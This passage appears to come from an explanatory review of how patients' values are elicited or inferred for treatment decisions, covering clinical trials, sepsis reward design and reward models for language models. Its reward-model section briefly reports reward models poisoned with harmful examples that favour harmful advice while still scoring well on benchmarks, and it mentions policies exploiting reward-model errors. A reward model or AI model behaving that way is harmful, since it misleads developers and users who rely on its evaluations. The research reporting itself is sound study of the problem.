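| Fewest strokes prevented to justify aspirin | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with aspirin | 14.7 | 6.7 |

The patients valued avoiding a stroke more, and avoiding a bleed less, than the physicians did. All the differences were statistically significant except the one for strokes with aspirin. The average patient would accept either drug if it caused 14 extra bleeds, but the average physician would not.

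Suppose patients think one stroke is as bad as ten bleeds, while doctors think it is as bad as five. Warfarin prevents two strokes and causes 14 bleeds. Preventing two strokes is as good as preventing 20 bleeds by the patients' values, so they should take warfarin, but only 10 by the doctors' values, so they don't prescribe it. Inverse reinforcement learning would correctly recover the doctors' ratio of five to one, and more records would make that estimate more precise without moving it toward the patients' ratio.

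Devereaux and colleagues collected interview answers, and a physician might still prescribe warfarin to a patient who asked for it. But *Patients' perspectives on taking warfarin* (Dantas, Thompson and colleagues, 2004) describes reluctance to prescribe it as a real problem, especially for elderly patients, who are more likely to bleed. One possible reason is that doctors see the bleeds their prescriptions cause but never know which strokes they prevented. Patients and physicians also had different priorities in *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, a survey of 152 patients and 164 physicians. The patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull.

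Replacing the doctors' average with the patients' average would not be enough for individual care. The Canadian patients' limits for bleeds with warfarin had a standard deviation of 7.1, which means that many patients had limits far below or far above 17 bleeds.

### Other reasons for a choice

Doctors also act on information that the records leave out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which doctors always give one treatment to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. Every decision is correct. But if the database omits blood pressure, the second treatment seems better for everyone, and the doctors seem to be wrong a quarter of the time. A system that maximized the inferred reward would give everyone the second treatment, which is wrong for a quarter of patients.

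A patient's own wishes can be lost in the same way. The method of Luckett and colleagues gives two patients with identical records the same weights. If one of them tells her doctor that she cannot bear a certain side effect and the doctor changes her prescription, the model treats the change as a mistake, even though it is the clearest sign of a preference in the dataset.

If every doctor in a hospital follows the same guidelines, ten thousand prescriptions reveal little more about values than one does, and the values are those of the committee that wrote the guidelines. Bed shortages can make doctors look as if they care less about sending a patient home too early. In the main STEP-BD analysis, insurance had the largest estimated effect of any characteristic on the weight, with insured patients apparently caring more about depression relative to mania. The estimate was very uncertain, so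 this could be chance. If the effect is real, it is more likely to come from what clinicians can prescribe than from how much patients mind being depressed.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides of a computer's recommendations to correct those recommendations, whereas much earlier work treated the clinician as mistaken. An override is more informative than an ordinary prescription because the clinician saw the alternative and rejected it. She may still have rejected it out of habit, so it would help to ask her why, and whether the reason was hers or the patient's.

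### Why a SMART has no expert to imitate

Randomization removes many of these problems, but it also removes the decisions that inverse reinforcement learning needs. In a SMART, chance determines which treatment a patient gets, so the assignments reveal nothing about an expert's aims. If half of similar patients get exercise and half get duloxetine, the best-fitting reward assigns the two treatments equal value. Luckett and colleagues say that their method does not apply to the randomized part of STEP-BD, and one of their formal assumptions excludes clinicians who are right exactly half the time for every patient.

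Some assignments in a SMART are not random. In BEST, the investigators' rule was that patients who were doing well stayed on their first treatment. Patients can also refuse a treatment or drop out, which reveals something about their treatment preferences but much less about how they weigh outcomes.

Researchers can combine trial data with records of ordinary care. Luckett and colleagues used the randomized part of STEP-BD to help choose which characteristics should predict outcomes, and the records of ordinary care to estimate the weights. In a new trial, investigators can avoid guessing the weights by asking the patients, as in BEST.

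Statisticians can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to a treatment rule they have computed themselves. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024) uses this method to find a weighted sum of outcomes for which the rule is approximately optimal. Doctors could then see the rule's trade-offs and decide whether they agree.

### Survival as the reward in sepsis

Many researchers skip inference and write the reward by hand. The best-known example is the AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018), which learned from intensive-care records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, cite it among the systems whose reward depends only on survival.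 The reward is zero until the last step, when it is +R if the patient survives and −R if she dies.

Survival is easy to measure, and few people would object to it as a goal. But if the reward is based only on survival, all survivors get the same score, whatever their quality of life. Suppose one treatment saves 80% of patients, half of whom end up with a utility of 0.90 and half with 0.30. Another saves 76%, all with a utility of 0.90. The first treatment earns the higher survival reward, but if death has a utility of 0, its expected utility is only 0.48, compared with 0.68 for the second. The reward also comes only at the end, which makes it hard for the system to learn which earlier decisions mattered.

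Even with better rewards, records of past treatment can mislead. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture. If doctors give high doses mainly to patients who are dying, high doses can appear to cause deaths. A system may also recommend rare treatments where there is least evidence about them. Zhao's ladder of evidence runs from defining the problem, through several kinds of checks on old data, to prospective studies and monitoring after deployment. A high score on old records belongs on the lower rungs and does not show that patients would do better.

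Other hand-written rewards for sepsis give feedback at every step, based on organ function or vital signs. Researchers then have to decide how much a small improvement in a blood test is worth compared with survival, and patients' values don't enter into that decision either.

### Learning from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues wanted a reward that would distinguish between good and bad recoveries. They used records of 25,370 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, each with a discharge summary, the doctor's account of the patient's time in hospital. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5:

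| Score | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid or possibly avoidable decline |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting problems, or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The language model also rated how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment, so that less relevant ones would count for less. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time.

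The researchers then paired patients with different scores and used a Bradley-Terry model to learn a reward whose total should be higher for the treatment course with the higher score. As in most reward learning, the total was the sum of the rewards at each step, and each step here lasted four hours. They used the learned reward to train a policy that chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

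Nobody treated patients with this policy. The researchers instead measured how far clinicians' decisions had departed from it and compared this with what happened to the patients, adjusting for age and how ill they were at the start. They did the same for a policy trained on survival alone. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement went with these differences:

| Outcome | Policy from summaries | Policy from survival |
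|---|---|---|
| Days free of organ support in the first week | 0.84 fewer | 0.62 fewer |
| Time until shock resolved | 7.8 hours longer | 5.1 hours longer |
| Odds of dying in hospital | 1.62 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

The policy based on summaries matched the survival policy on deaths and was more strongly linked to recovery. The pattern was similar, though mostly weaker, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

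However, the comparison favours policies that recommend fewer vasopressors, because the researchers count a patient on vasopressors as neither free of organ support nor out of shock. If a policy recommends low doses, the treatment of patients who received high doses will differ from its advice, and those patients will also score badly on both measures, whether or not they needed the drugs. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start cannot account for those who got worse later. The policy from summaries did favour minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, which may explain part of its advantage.

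It is also unclear whose preferences the policy follows. Doctors wrote the summaries, researchers wrote the scoring instructions and a language model applied them, but nobody asked the patients. Under the instructions, a move to hospice or comfort care strongly favours a score of 3. A woman who refuses further treatment and goes home to die as she wished would therefore score lower than one who survives with serious disabilities she never wanted. A slow, expected death scores higher than a sudden one, although many people would prefer to die quickly. The agreement between the language model and the clinicians shows that both applied the instructions in much the same way, but not that patients would rank the outcomes like this.

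The distances between scores are another assumption. The training objective targets as much separation between scores of 1 and 2, which are both deaths, as between 4 and 5. Someone who cares how well she recovers but not how she dies would want no gap between 1 and 2. A standard gamble or time trade-off could measure these distances, at least among people well enough to answer. The summaries may also record what a patient asked for or refused, and researchers could use a language model to find this.

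### Sensitivity to the reward, and absolute limits

Zhao argues that researchers should make testing how their results change with the definition of the reward one of their main analyses. If small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, a study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". The fall in the STEP-BD weight from 0.60 to 0.10 is a warning sign of such a problem, although the treatment rules had similar estimated results. For sepsis, researchers could move hospice care up or down the scale, or change the gaps between scores, and see which recommendations change. Doctors and patients could then focus on the choices that depend on the disputed values.

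Some requirements should not be part of the reward. Zhao warns against representing absolute clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because a system can accept a penalty in exchange for a large enough gain. Suppose survival is worth 100 points, and the penalty for giving a patient a drug to which she is severely allergic is 5 points. If the system estimates that the drug would raise her chance of survival by 6 percentage points, it will give her the drug. A penalty of 50 points would prevent this, unless the system badly overestimates the benefit. Such errors are most likely for treatments that doctors almost never give, since there are few records to correct them.

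If clinicians never give the drug to allergic patients, we cannot infer from their choices how large the penalty should be, just as unanimous choices cannot determine the distances between scores in the Bradley-Terry model. Removing the drug from the list of available actions for these patients is safer. The same approach does not work for bad outcomes such as death, because almost every treatment carries some risk of death.

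A patient's refusal should work in the same way. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion is asking her doctors to rule it out, not to count her refusal as a penalty that large enough benefits could outweigh. The system can follow her refusal only if researchers define its actions so that what she refuses is separate from what she accepts. Tan and colleagues counted blood products and ordinary intravenous fluids as one treatment, so their policy could not recommend fluids while excluding blood.

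## Trials of decisions based on elicited utilities

A clinic that doubts its thermometer can compare it with a better one. Nobody has an instrument that shows how good a health state really is to a patient, so researchers have to test utilities indirectly. They can check five things:

- Repeatability: the patient gives the same answer a few weeks later. Someone who answers 0.50 to every question passes this test.
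- Logical consistency: she gives worse states lower utilities. This catches careless answers, but any numbers in the right order will pass.
- Agreement with other measures: her standard gamble matches her time trade-off. The two can agree because they share a bias, such as loss aversion.
- Prediction of choices: her utilities favour the treatment she goes on to choose. Her choice may itself be a mistake, or the interview may have influenced it.
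- Better results: patients do better when their doctors use the utilities than when they don't.

Testing whether elicited utilities help doctors choose better treatments takes a randomized trial. The trial has to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on those utilities, such as strokes, survival or later regret. If a doctor picks the treatment with the highest expected utility according to a patient's answers, and researchers then score that choice with the same answers, the method will look good even if the patient answered at random.

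Two British trials of the early 2000s came close to this. In both, a computer combined patients' own utilities with medical evidence to recommend a treatment, and the investigators randomized patients to get this help or not.

### The DARTS II trial

DARTS II was about atrial fibrillation and the choice between warfarin and aspirin. According to ISRCTN's *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002), the investigators recruited people over 60 who had never had a stroke and randomized them to three arms. Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, describe what happened in each:

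| Arm | Consultation |
|---|---|
| Guidelines | The doctor gave advice from paper guidelines |
| Implicit tool | A computer showed the patient her own risks and benefits, and she and the doctor decided together |
| Explicit tool | The same, but she also answered standard gambles, and the computer used her utilities in a Markov decision analysis |

A Markov model divides the future into equal periods, such as years. In each period the patient is in one health state, and she has a certain chance of moving to another state in the next. For each treatment, the computer adds up the utility she can expect over all the periods.

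Suppose a patient has ten years ahead of her, with a yearly stroke risk of 4% on aspirin and 2% on warfarin. She gives life after a stroke a utility of 0.40, and we ignore bleeding and early death. On aspirin she can expect 8.0 years before a stroke and 2.0 after one, which is worth 8.8 QALYs if each year before a stroke has a utility of 1. On warfarin she can expect 9.0 years before a stroke and 1.0 after. But warfarin means regular blood tests and worry about bleeding, so she may give a stroke-free year on it a utility below 1. If she gives it 0.97, warfarin is worth 9.1 QALYs and she should take it. If she gives it 0.92, warfarin is worth 8.7 and she should take aspirin.

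The advice changes at a utility of 0.94, so in a standard gamble the doctor has to find out whether she would accept a 6% risk of immediate death to be free of warfarin and its blood tests. A patient who understood the question perfectly might still struggle to say whether her limit was 3% or 8%.

Many patients in DARTS II did not get that far. Researchers observed the consultations and interviewed patients, 30 of whom took part in the study reported in *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial*. They concluded that the standard gamble confused patients and was unlikely to produce valid data on their values. The investigators stopped the arm that used it in October 2003.

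The exercise was also slow. Kaner and colleagues filmed 29 of the first 31 consultations. The median length was 21 minutes with the guidelines, 31 with the implicit tool and 44 with the explicit one, compared with about ten for an ordinary consultation. In the eight consultations that used the explicit tool, the gambles took between 28% and 51% of the time. Consultations did not get shorter as the doctors gained experience.

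This is evidence against one version of the standard gamble, given by one doctor to a few patients with a median age in the seventies. Most of the patients filmed were already on warfarin, so the question may have seemed pointless to them. Other researchers have had older or sicker people complete gambles, but completing a gamble doesn't show that a patient understood it. Without the observers, the DARTS II investigators would have had a utility from each patient and a recommendation calculated from it, and might never have noticed a problem.

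### What the remaining patients chose

The trial continued with the other two arms and 109 patients. Thomson, Eccles and colleagues (2007), in *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment*, found that among patients not already on warfarin, 15 of 16 in the guidelines arm started it, compared with 4 of 16 who used the computer.

Thomson and colleagues were concerned that the tool had reduced the use of an effective treatment. Whether this was bad for the patients depends on what they valued. If the 12 who declined warfarin minded taking it more than they feared a stroke, the tool had helped them avoid a treatment they didn't want, and the doctor giving advice from guidelines may have talked some patients into taking it. If they feared strokes more, the tool had put them off a drug they should have taken. Their utilities might have helped settle this,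 but the investigators had dropped the only arm that measured them.

The comparison also changed several things at once. One group saw their personal risks on a screen and shared the decision, while the other got direct advice, and a different doctor ran each arm. A persuasive doctor could account for part of the difference. It is also unclear how much patients shared in the decisions. In the filmed consultations, doctors did about 60% of the talking in the guidelines arm and 65% with the implicit tool.

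A later trial, *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, also tested a tool for use during the consultation. The tool improved several aspects of how doctors and patients made the decision but had no significant effect on which treatment they chose. Newer drugs were available by then, and the trial compared the tool with standard care. The large drop in warfarin use in DARTS II was based on only 32 patients, so it would be unwise to expect a drop that large elsewhere.

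### The DiAMOND trial

In the second trial, DiAMOND, investigators randomized 742 pregnant women who had had one caesarean section and had to decide whether to plan another or try for a vaginal birth. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) describes three arms. One group had usual care. A second also used a computer program that described the possible outcomes for mother and baby and their probabilities.

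The third group had usual care and a decision analysis program, which described the same outcomes without giving their probabilities. Each woman rated every outcome from 0 to 1 by marking a line. The program combined her ratings with the probabilities and gave her a printout showing the option with the highest expected utility.

Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007), in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery*, report that 37% of women in the decision analysis group had a vaginal birth, compared with 30% under usual care. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.42 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 2.14), so the data are compatible with a doubling of the odds, no effect or a slight reduction. The rate in the information group was similar to that under usual care.

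The other main outcome was decisional conflict, measured with a 16-item questionnaire about how unsure a person feels and why, for example because she lacks information. On its 100-point scale, the information program lowered conflict by 6.2 points and the decision analysis by 4.0. The protocol set the smallest important difference at about 5.25 points, so only the information program's effect exceeded it. DARTS II found a reduction of 0.18 with its computer tool, which is about 4.5 points on the 100-point scale if the investigators used the questionnaire's usual range of 1 to 5.

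The average effect in similar trials is smaller still. In the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making*, decision aids for women with a previous caesarean lowered conflict by 2.4 points (confidence interval 0.1 to 4.8). Results differed between these trials by more than chance would explain.

Decisional conflict scores are a poor test of whether the elicited utilities were right. A woman may feel less torn because she has worked out what she wants or because a computer has told her what to do, so a confident recommendation based on randomly chosen utilities might lower her score as much as one based on her own.

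### Revealing a preference or changing it

If the decision analysis did increase vaginal births, it may be because many women already had values that favoured vaginal birth and the program worked out what followed from them. The printout may instead have persuaded women to do something they would not otherwise have wanted.

The information group helps a little here. These women saw the same descriptions of outcomes, as well as the probabilities, but did not have more vaginal births. So a real effect would have to come from rating the outcomes or from the recommendation, not from learning about the outcomes alone.

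The rating method could have biased the recommendation. People avoid the ends of a line when they rate outcomes on it, which makes minor problems look worse than they do in a gamble. Suppose a planned caesarean always means a slow recovery, while a planned vaginal birth has a 2% chance of an injury with a utility of 0.20 and otherwise goes perfectly. The vaginal birth has an expected utility of 0.984. A woman who would accept at most a 1% risk of death to avoid the slow recovery gives it a utility of 0.99, so she should have the caesarean. If she marks the same recovery at 0.90 on a line, the program will recommend a vaginal birth.

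In the real decision, vaginal birth also has common minor harms, so the bias could go either way. The program did not show the woman the probabilities, so if the printout surprised her, she could not tell whether her ratings were wrong, the probabilities differed from what she had assumed, or she really did prefer the other option. She also gave her ratings months before labour, when she might underestimate how much she would want the pain to stop.

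Investigators could separate the two explanations by asking every woman to rate the outcomes and then randomizing which of them see the recommendation. If the women who don't see it choose the recommended option as often as those who do, the printout isn't affecting women's choices. If they choose it much less often, the printout is affecting choices, and investigators would then need to find out whether the women who followed it were glad afterwards.

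### When patients' utilities disagree with guidelines

Elicited utilities can improve care only if they would change some patients' treatment, as they probably would in atrial fibrillation. In *The impact of patients' preferences on the treatment of atrial fibrillation* (2000), Joanne Protheroe and colleagues carried out individual decision analyses with 97 patients aged 70 to 85. The analysis favoured warfarin for 59 of them (61%), considerably fewer than would have received it under guidelines.

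Actual prescriptions matched the analyses even less well. Of the 59 patients whose analysis favoured warfarin, 28 were not taking it, and 17 of the other 38 were taking it. The analysis of a patient's utilities was therefore little help in predicting what her doctor had prescribed.

*Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) compared guidelines with eight studies that measured or modelled patients' preferences. It used treatment thresholds, which make such different studies easier to compare. In the ten-year example above, if warfarin always halves the risk of stroke, a patient who gives a year on warfarin a utility of 0.97 should take the drug once her yearly stroke risk on aspirin is above about 2%. For a patient who gives it 0.92, the threshold is about 5%. A guideline with a single threshold of 3% would give the wrong advice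 to the first patient if her risk were 2.5%, and to the second if hers were 4%.

However, patients' utilities can conflict with guidelines because the patients gave confused answers, so a conflict doesn't show that the utilities are right. To test whether they are, investigators would have to treat some patients according to their own utilities and others according to the guidelines, and follow both groups.

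Such a trial would need to be large, because most patients would get the same treatment either way. Suppose using individual utilities changes the treatment of one patient in five, and each of these patients gains 0.05 in utility. The average gain across all patients is 0.01. If utilities have a standard deviation of 0.20, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that gain needs about 6,300 patients in each group. If the investigators instead measured everyone's utilities first and randomized only those for whom the two approaches disagree, they would need about 250 in each group, after interviewing about 2,500 people.

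### Getting the treatment one prefers

Trials of "patient preference" often test whether people do better when they get the treatment they wanted, rather than testing decisions based on elicited utilities. A patient might benefit because she expects the treatment to work, does her exercises more faithfully or is less disappointed, and none of these reasons depends on how she weighs outcomes.

*Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008) provides the best evidence on back pain and similar problems. Its main analysis pooled patients' data from eight trials of treatments for musculoskeletal conditions. In each trial, investigators asked patients which treatment they preferred and then randomized them regardless of their answers.

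Patients who happened to get their preferred treatment did slightly better than those who had no preference, by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.31). But having a preference is not random. People who know what they want may be more motivated, or may have already tried other treatments. The fairer comparison is between patients who got the treatment they preferred and patients who preferred one but got the other, since only chance separated them. The difference was almost the same, at 0.15, but the interval (−0.04 to 0.34) includes zero, so there may be no effect.

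Patients in such trials usually know which treatment they are having and rate their own pain. A patient who is pleased with her treatment may rate the same pain as milder, so even a clear result would leave some doubt about how much patients had gained.

Marianthie Wank and colleagues extended the idea to sequences of treatments in *A Partially Randomized Patient Preference, Sequential, Multiple-Assignment, Randomized Trial Design* (2024). In this design (PRPP-SMART), investigators ask each patient whether she prefers one of the first treatments. They give her the one she prefers, or randomize her if she has no preference. Patients who don't respond go through the same procedure with the second treatments. With two options at each stage, there are four sequences of treatments, and patients can get each treatment by preference or by randomization, which makes 16 groups to compare.

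The design lets people who would refuse randomization take part, and it is closer to ordinary care. However, patients with strong preferences are never randomized to a treatment they don't want. If those who chose exercise do better than those who were assigned it, the investigators must still determine whether choosing helped or whether fitter people chose exercise.

By itself, a PRPP-SMART tests only treatment preferences. It could also collect utilities, which would show whether patients choose the treatments that are best according to their own utilities.

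### Accuracy tests for reward models

Developers of language models test a reward model by giving it pairs of answers that people have already compared. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher reward. This corresponds to checking whether a patient's utilities predict her choices. Developers can then run the equivalent of a clinical trial by training a policy on the reward model and measuring how good the policy is. They can repeat this with dozens of reward models, so they know much more than doctors do about whether the first test predicts the second.

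In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared 113 reward models on an accuracy test with four answers to choose from. They then had a language model write 16 answers to each of many questions and let each reward model pick the best, a method called best-of-N sampling. A reward model's accuracy on the test correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its picks.

Accuracy was much less useful when they trained a language model on the rewards. Among 17 reward models, very low scores went with poor results, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the test led to similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers did badly because their base model differed from that of the policy being trained.

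Several other groups have looked for a link between accuracy and results. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested six reward models on questions where the better answer depends on who is asking. *R-Align* (2026) covers reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, used personalized reward models to steer a language model's choice of words and compared the output with what the users had written.

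| Test | What accuracy had to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Quality of the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| Shang and colleagues | Improvement after training | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Ma and colleagues | Quality of the best of 16 answers | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Quality after training | 0.37 |
| *R-Align*, on one benchmark | Quality after training | 0.37 |
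| Rezk and colleagues | Similarity to the user's own writing | −0.15 to −0.11 |

These figures use different kinds of correlation, and some are weaker evidence than they seem. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. It beat two older benchmarks, but a rank correlation across six reward models must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. In *R-Align*, the reward models' accuracies ranged from 73% to 76%, which leaves little room for a strong correlation. The low figures therefore don't prove that accuracy is useless, but a developer could not safely use it to choose between two decent reward models.

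### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the answers matters, so a reward model that ranks everything correctly always makes the best pick. Training also depends on the distances between rewards. In a simple version, training pushes the policy towards an answer with a force of

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

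Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, the push towards the good answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.005, which is fifty times weaker, even though both reward models are 100% accurate. Multiplying all the rewards by fifty would solve the problem here, but a reward model may use most of its range on answers that the policy never gives.

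Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the policy is likely to produce. In their experiments, a perfectly accurate model with this flaw improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one round of training, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of the rewards and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The inaccurate models were riskier in long training, when the policy can start to exploit their errors.

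The effect of an error also depends on which answer it concerns. A mistaken reward for an answer the policy almost never gives has little effect, just as a patient's utility for blindness doesn't matter when none of her treatments can cause it. Shang and colleagues proved that some errors help. Suppose a policy gives a useless answer 70% of the time, a mediocre one 29% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. By the formula above, training pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer about twelve times as strongly as towards the excellent one, and the policy can get stuck giving the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, training makes only the excellent answer more likely.

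They saw something similar when they trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier and the model got half marks for following it, the model sometimes learned only that one. Giving it full marks for following both instructions, and no marks otherwise, could teach it both. A doctor choosing among four treatments can compare them all directly, so she won't get stuck this way.

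The length of training can also change which reward model is better. In one experiment, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a reward model trained for the task with an off-the-shelf one. The policy that learned from the trained model was ahead early on and reached a rating of 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the off-the-shelf model. When the reward models gave verdicts without reasoning first, the policy that learned from the trained model stayed ahead throughout.

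High average accuracy can also hide a serious fault. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models on a narrow set of harmful examples. Two of the models then preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of new pairs, yet lost less than 5.5 points on a standard benchmark. Both scored higher than an unmodified reward model from another family, so a developer choosing by the benchmark would have picked a harmful model.

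*R-Align* offers a possible remedy that resembles what the observers did in DARTS II. It checks both whether a reward model picks the right answer and whether it does so for good reasons. This stricter score predicted the quality of the trained policy much better than accuracy did. The clinical equivalent would be asking a patient to explain her answer to the gamble before using it.

### Who judges the result

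Developers can run many more trials than doctors can, but their outcomes are often less trustworthy than a medical outcome such as a stroke, which can be identified without knowing the patient's utilities. Razin et al. and Shang et al. measured "true" improvement with another reward model, because asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much. Ma et al. used a language model as the judge and gave it a list of what each user wanted. Its choice of the better answer matched that of human raters in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, though the researchers had written those pairs to differ clearly.

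Rezk and colleagues avoided this by using text that people had written. The task was to write a title for a researcher's abstract in that researcher's style, and they scored each title by how many words it shared with the researcher's own. This measure is crude, since a good title can use different words, but it doesn't depend on a reward model.

They also showed why such a measure is needed. One reward model rated the titles it had helped to write above the language model's unaided titles 99.9% of the time, but those titles overlapped with researchers' own titles no more than did titles from methods whose reward models were 20 percentage points less accurate. With the largest language model, the best reward-based methods scored about 46 out of 100. Showing the language model a few of the researcher's earlier titles, with no reward model, scored 49.

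## Acting while a patient's preferences are uncertain

Even a good interview leaves some doubt about what a patient wants, but she still needs treatment. In the earlier example, treatment A scores 7 for efficacy and 4 for tolerability, treatment B scores 5 and 8, and A is better if her weight on efficacy is above two thirds. If her answers so far give a 60% chance that her weight is 0.70 and a 40% chance that it is 0.45, her doctor could ask another question, pick a treatment that does reasonably well with either weight, or explain both treatments and let her decide.

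### Choosing the next question

A question can improve the decision only if some answer to it would change the treatment. The patient's average weight is currently 0.60, so B is the better choice, with an expected score of 6.20 against 5.80 for A. If the doctor could learn her exact weight, there would be a 60% chance of choosing A, with an expected score of 6.10, and a 40% chance of choosing B, with an expected score of 6.65, for an overall expected score of 6.32. Knowing her preferences perfectly would therefore raise the expected score by 0.12 points, which is the most any interview could add.

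Real questions are worth less because patients sometimes answer incorrectly. Suppose the patient answers a yes/no question about her weight correctly 80% of the time. If her answer indicates 0.70, the doctor's average estimate of her weight rises to 0.664, just short of two thirds, so she should still have B. The question is therefore worth nothing for this decision, even though the doctor learns something about her preferences. If she answered correctly 90% of the time, the question would be worth 0.056.

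Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a whole interview on this calculation. The computer starts with a probability distribution over the patient's utilities, estimated from earlier patients, and finds the treatment plan with the highest expected utility. It then considers possible standard-gamble questions. Each one asks whether she would rather have a certain outcome for sure or a gamble with a chance s of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Her answer shows whether her utility u for that outcome is above or below s. The value of asking is

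P(u > s) × EU(best plan if u > s) + P(u < s) × EU(best plan if u < s) − EU(best plan now)

where EU is expected utility. The computer asks the question with the highest value, updates the distribution and repeats the process. Unlike an ordinary standard gamble, this interview can move to another outcome after a single answer.

The computer can ignore most of the infinitely many possible values of s. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, each plan's expected utility is a straight line in u, just as the scores of A and B are straight lines in w. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question always uses a value of s where two of these lines cross and the best plan changes.

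The interview stops when the expected loss from following the current plan is small enough. To estimate this loss, the computer draws many possible sets of utilities from the distribution and averages how far the current plan falls short of the best plan for each. In our example the expected loss is 0.12. This is a better test than stopping when no single question is worth asking. Two questions that the patient answers correctly 80% of the time would be worth 0.056 together if her mistakes are independent, even though either one alone is worth nothing.

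The computer can still choose its questions badly in such cases, because it plans only one question ahead. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the interview as a sequence of decisions, so the computer can plan further ahead and take into account the effort of answering.

Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on the utilities of 51 women from the prenatal testing study by Kuppermann and colleagues. The decision was whether to have either of that study's two tests, and then whether to continue the pregnancy. The model had 108 possible outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one. The researchers estimated the distribution from four fifths of the women and tested the interview on the rest. The ranges below cover mothers of different ages:

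| Result | Looser stopping rule | Stricter stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions for any woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The questions also tended to be easy to answer. People make most of their mistakes close to their indifference point, and the first question was on average 0.41 away from the woman's.

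However, the researchers only simulated this interview. They generated the answers from previously recorded utilities, so the simulated women never made a mistake, and they measured the losses with the same utilities. The method also treats every answer as certain, so if a real patient misunderstood the first gamble, it would permanently rule out her true utility. This is a serious weakness, given the confusion in DARTS II. A response model that allowed for mistakes would help, though the interview would then need more questions.

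A clinic may also have no earlier patients from whom to estimate a distribution. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier instead choose gamble questions to reduce the maximum regret, which is the most the patient could lose by not having the best option. If we know only that our patient's weight is between 0.45 and 0.70, A could be up to 1.30 points worse than B, while B could be at most 0.20 points worse than A, so B has the smaller maximum regret. This approach needs no probabilities, but an extreme weight that hardly any patient has can determine the choice.

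### Mean, modal and robust policies

Latent Utility Q-Learning gives a probability for each possible set of preference weights, based on the patient's answers. Zitovsky and colleagues define three policies for choosing a treatment from these probabilities:

- The mean policy averages the weights and picks the treatment with the highest score at that average.
- The modal policy works out the best treatment for each possible set of weights and picks the one most likely to be best.
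- The robust policy finds each treatment's lowest score over a region of plausible weights and picks the treatment whose lowest score is highest.

For our patient, if the two possible weights are the plausible region, the scores are:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Score if her weight is 0.70 | 6.10 | 5.90 |
| Score if her weight is 0.45 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Average score | 5.80 | 6.20 |
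| Chance of being the better treatment | 60% | 40% |
| Lowest score | 5.35 | 5.90 |

The mean and robust policies pick B, and the modal policy picks A. The modal policy doesn't account for how much better or worse A would be. A is better by 0.20 if her weight is 0.70 but worse by 1.30 if it is 0.45. Zitovsky and colleagues suggest using the modal policy when preferences are very uncertain and the aim is to give as many patients as possible the treatment that is best for them. Among 100 patients with these odds, A would be the better treatment for 60, but their combined score would be 40 points lower than with B.

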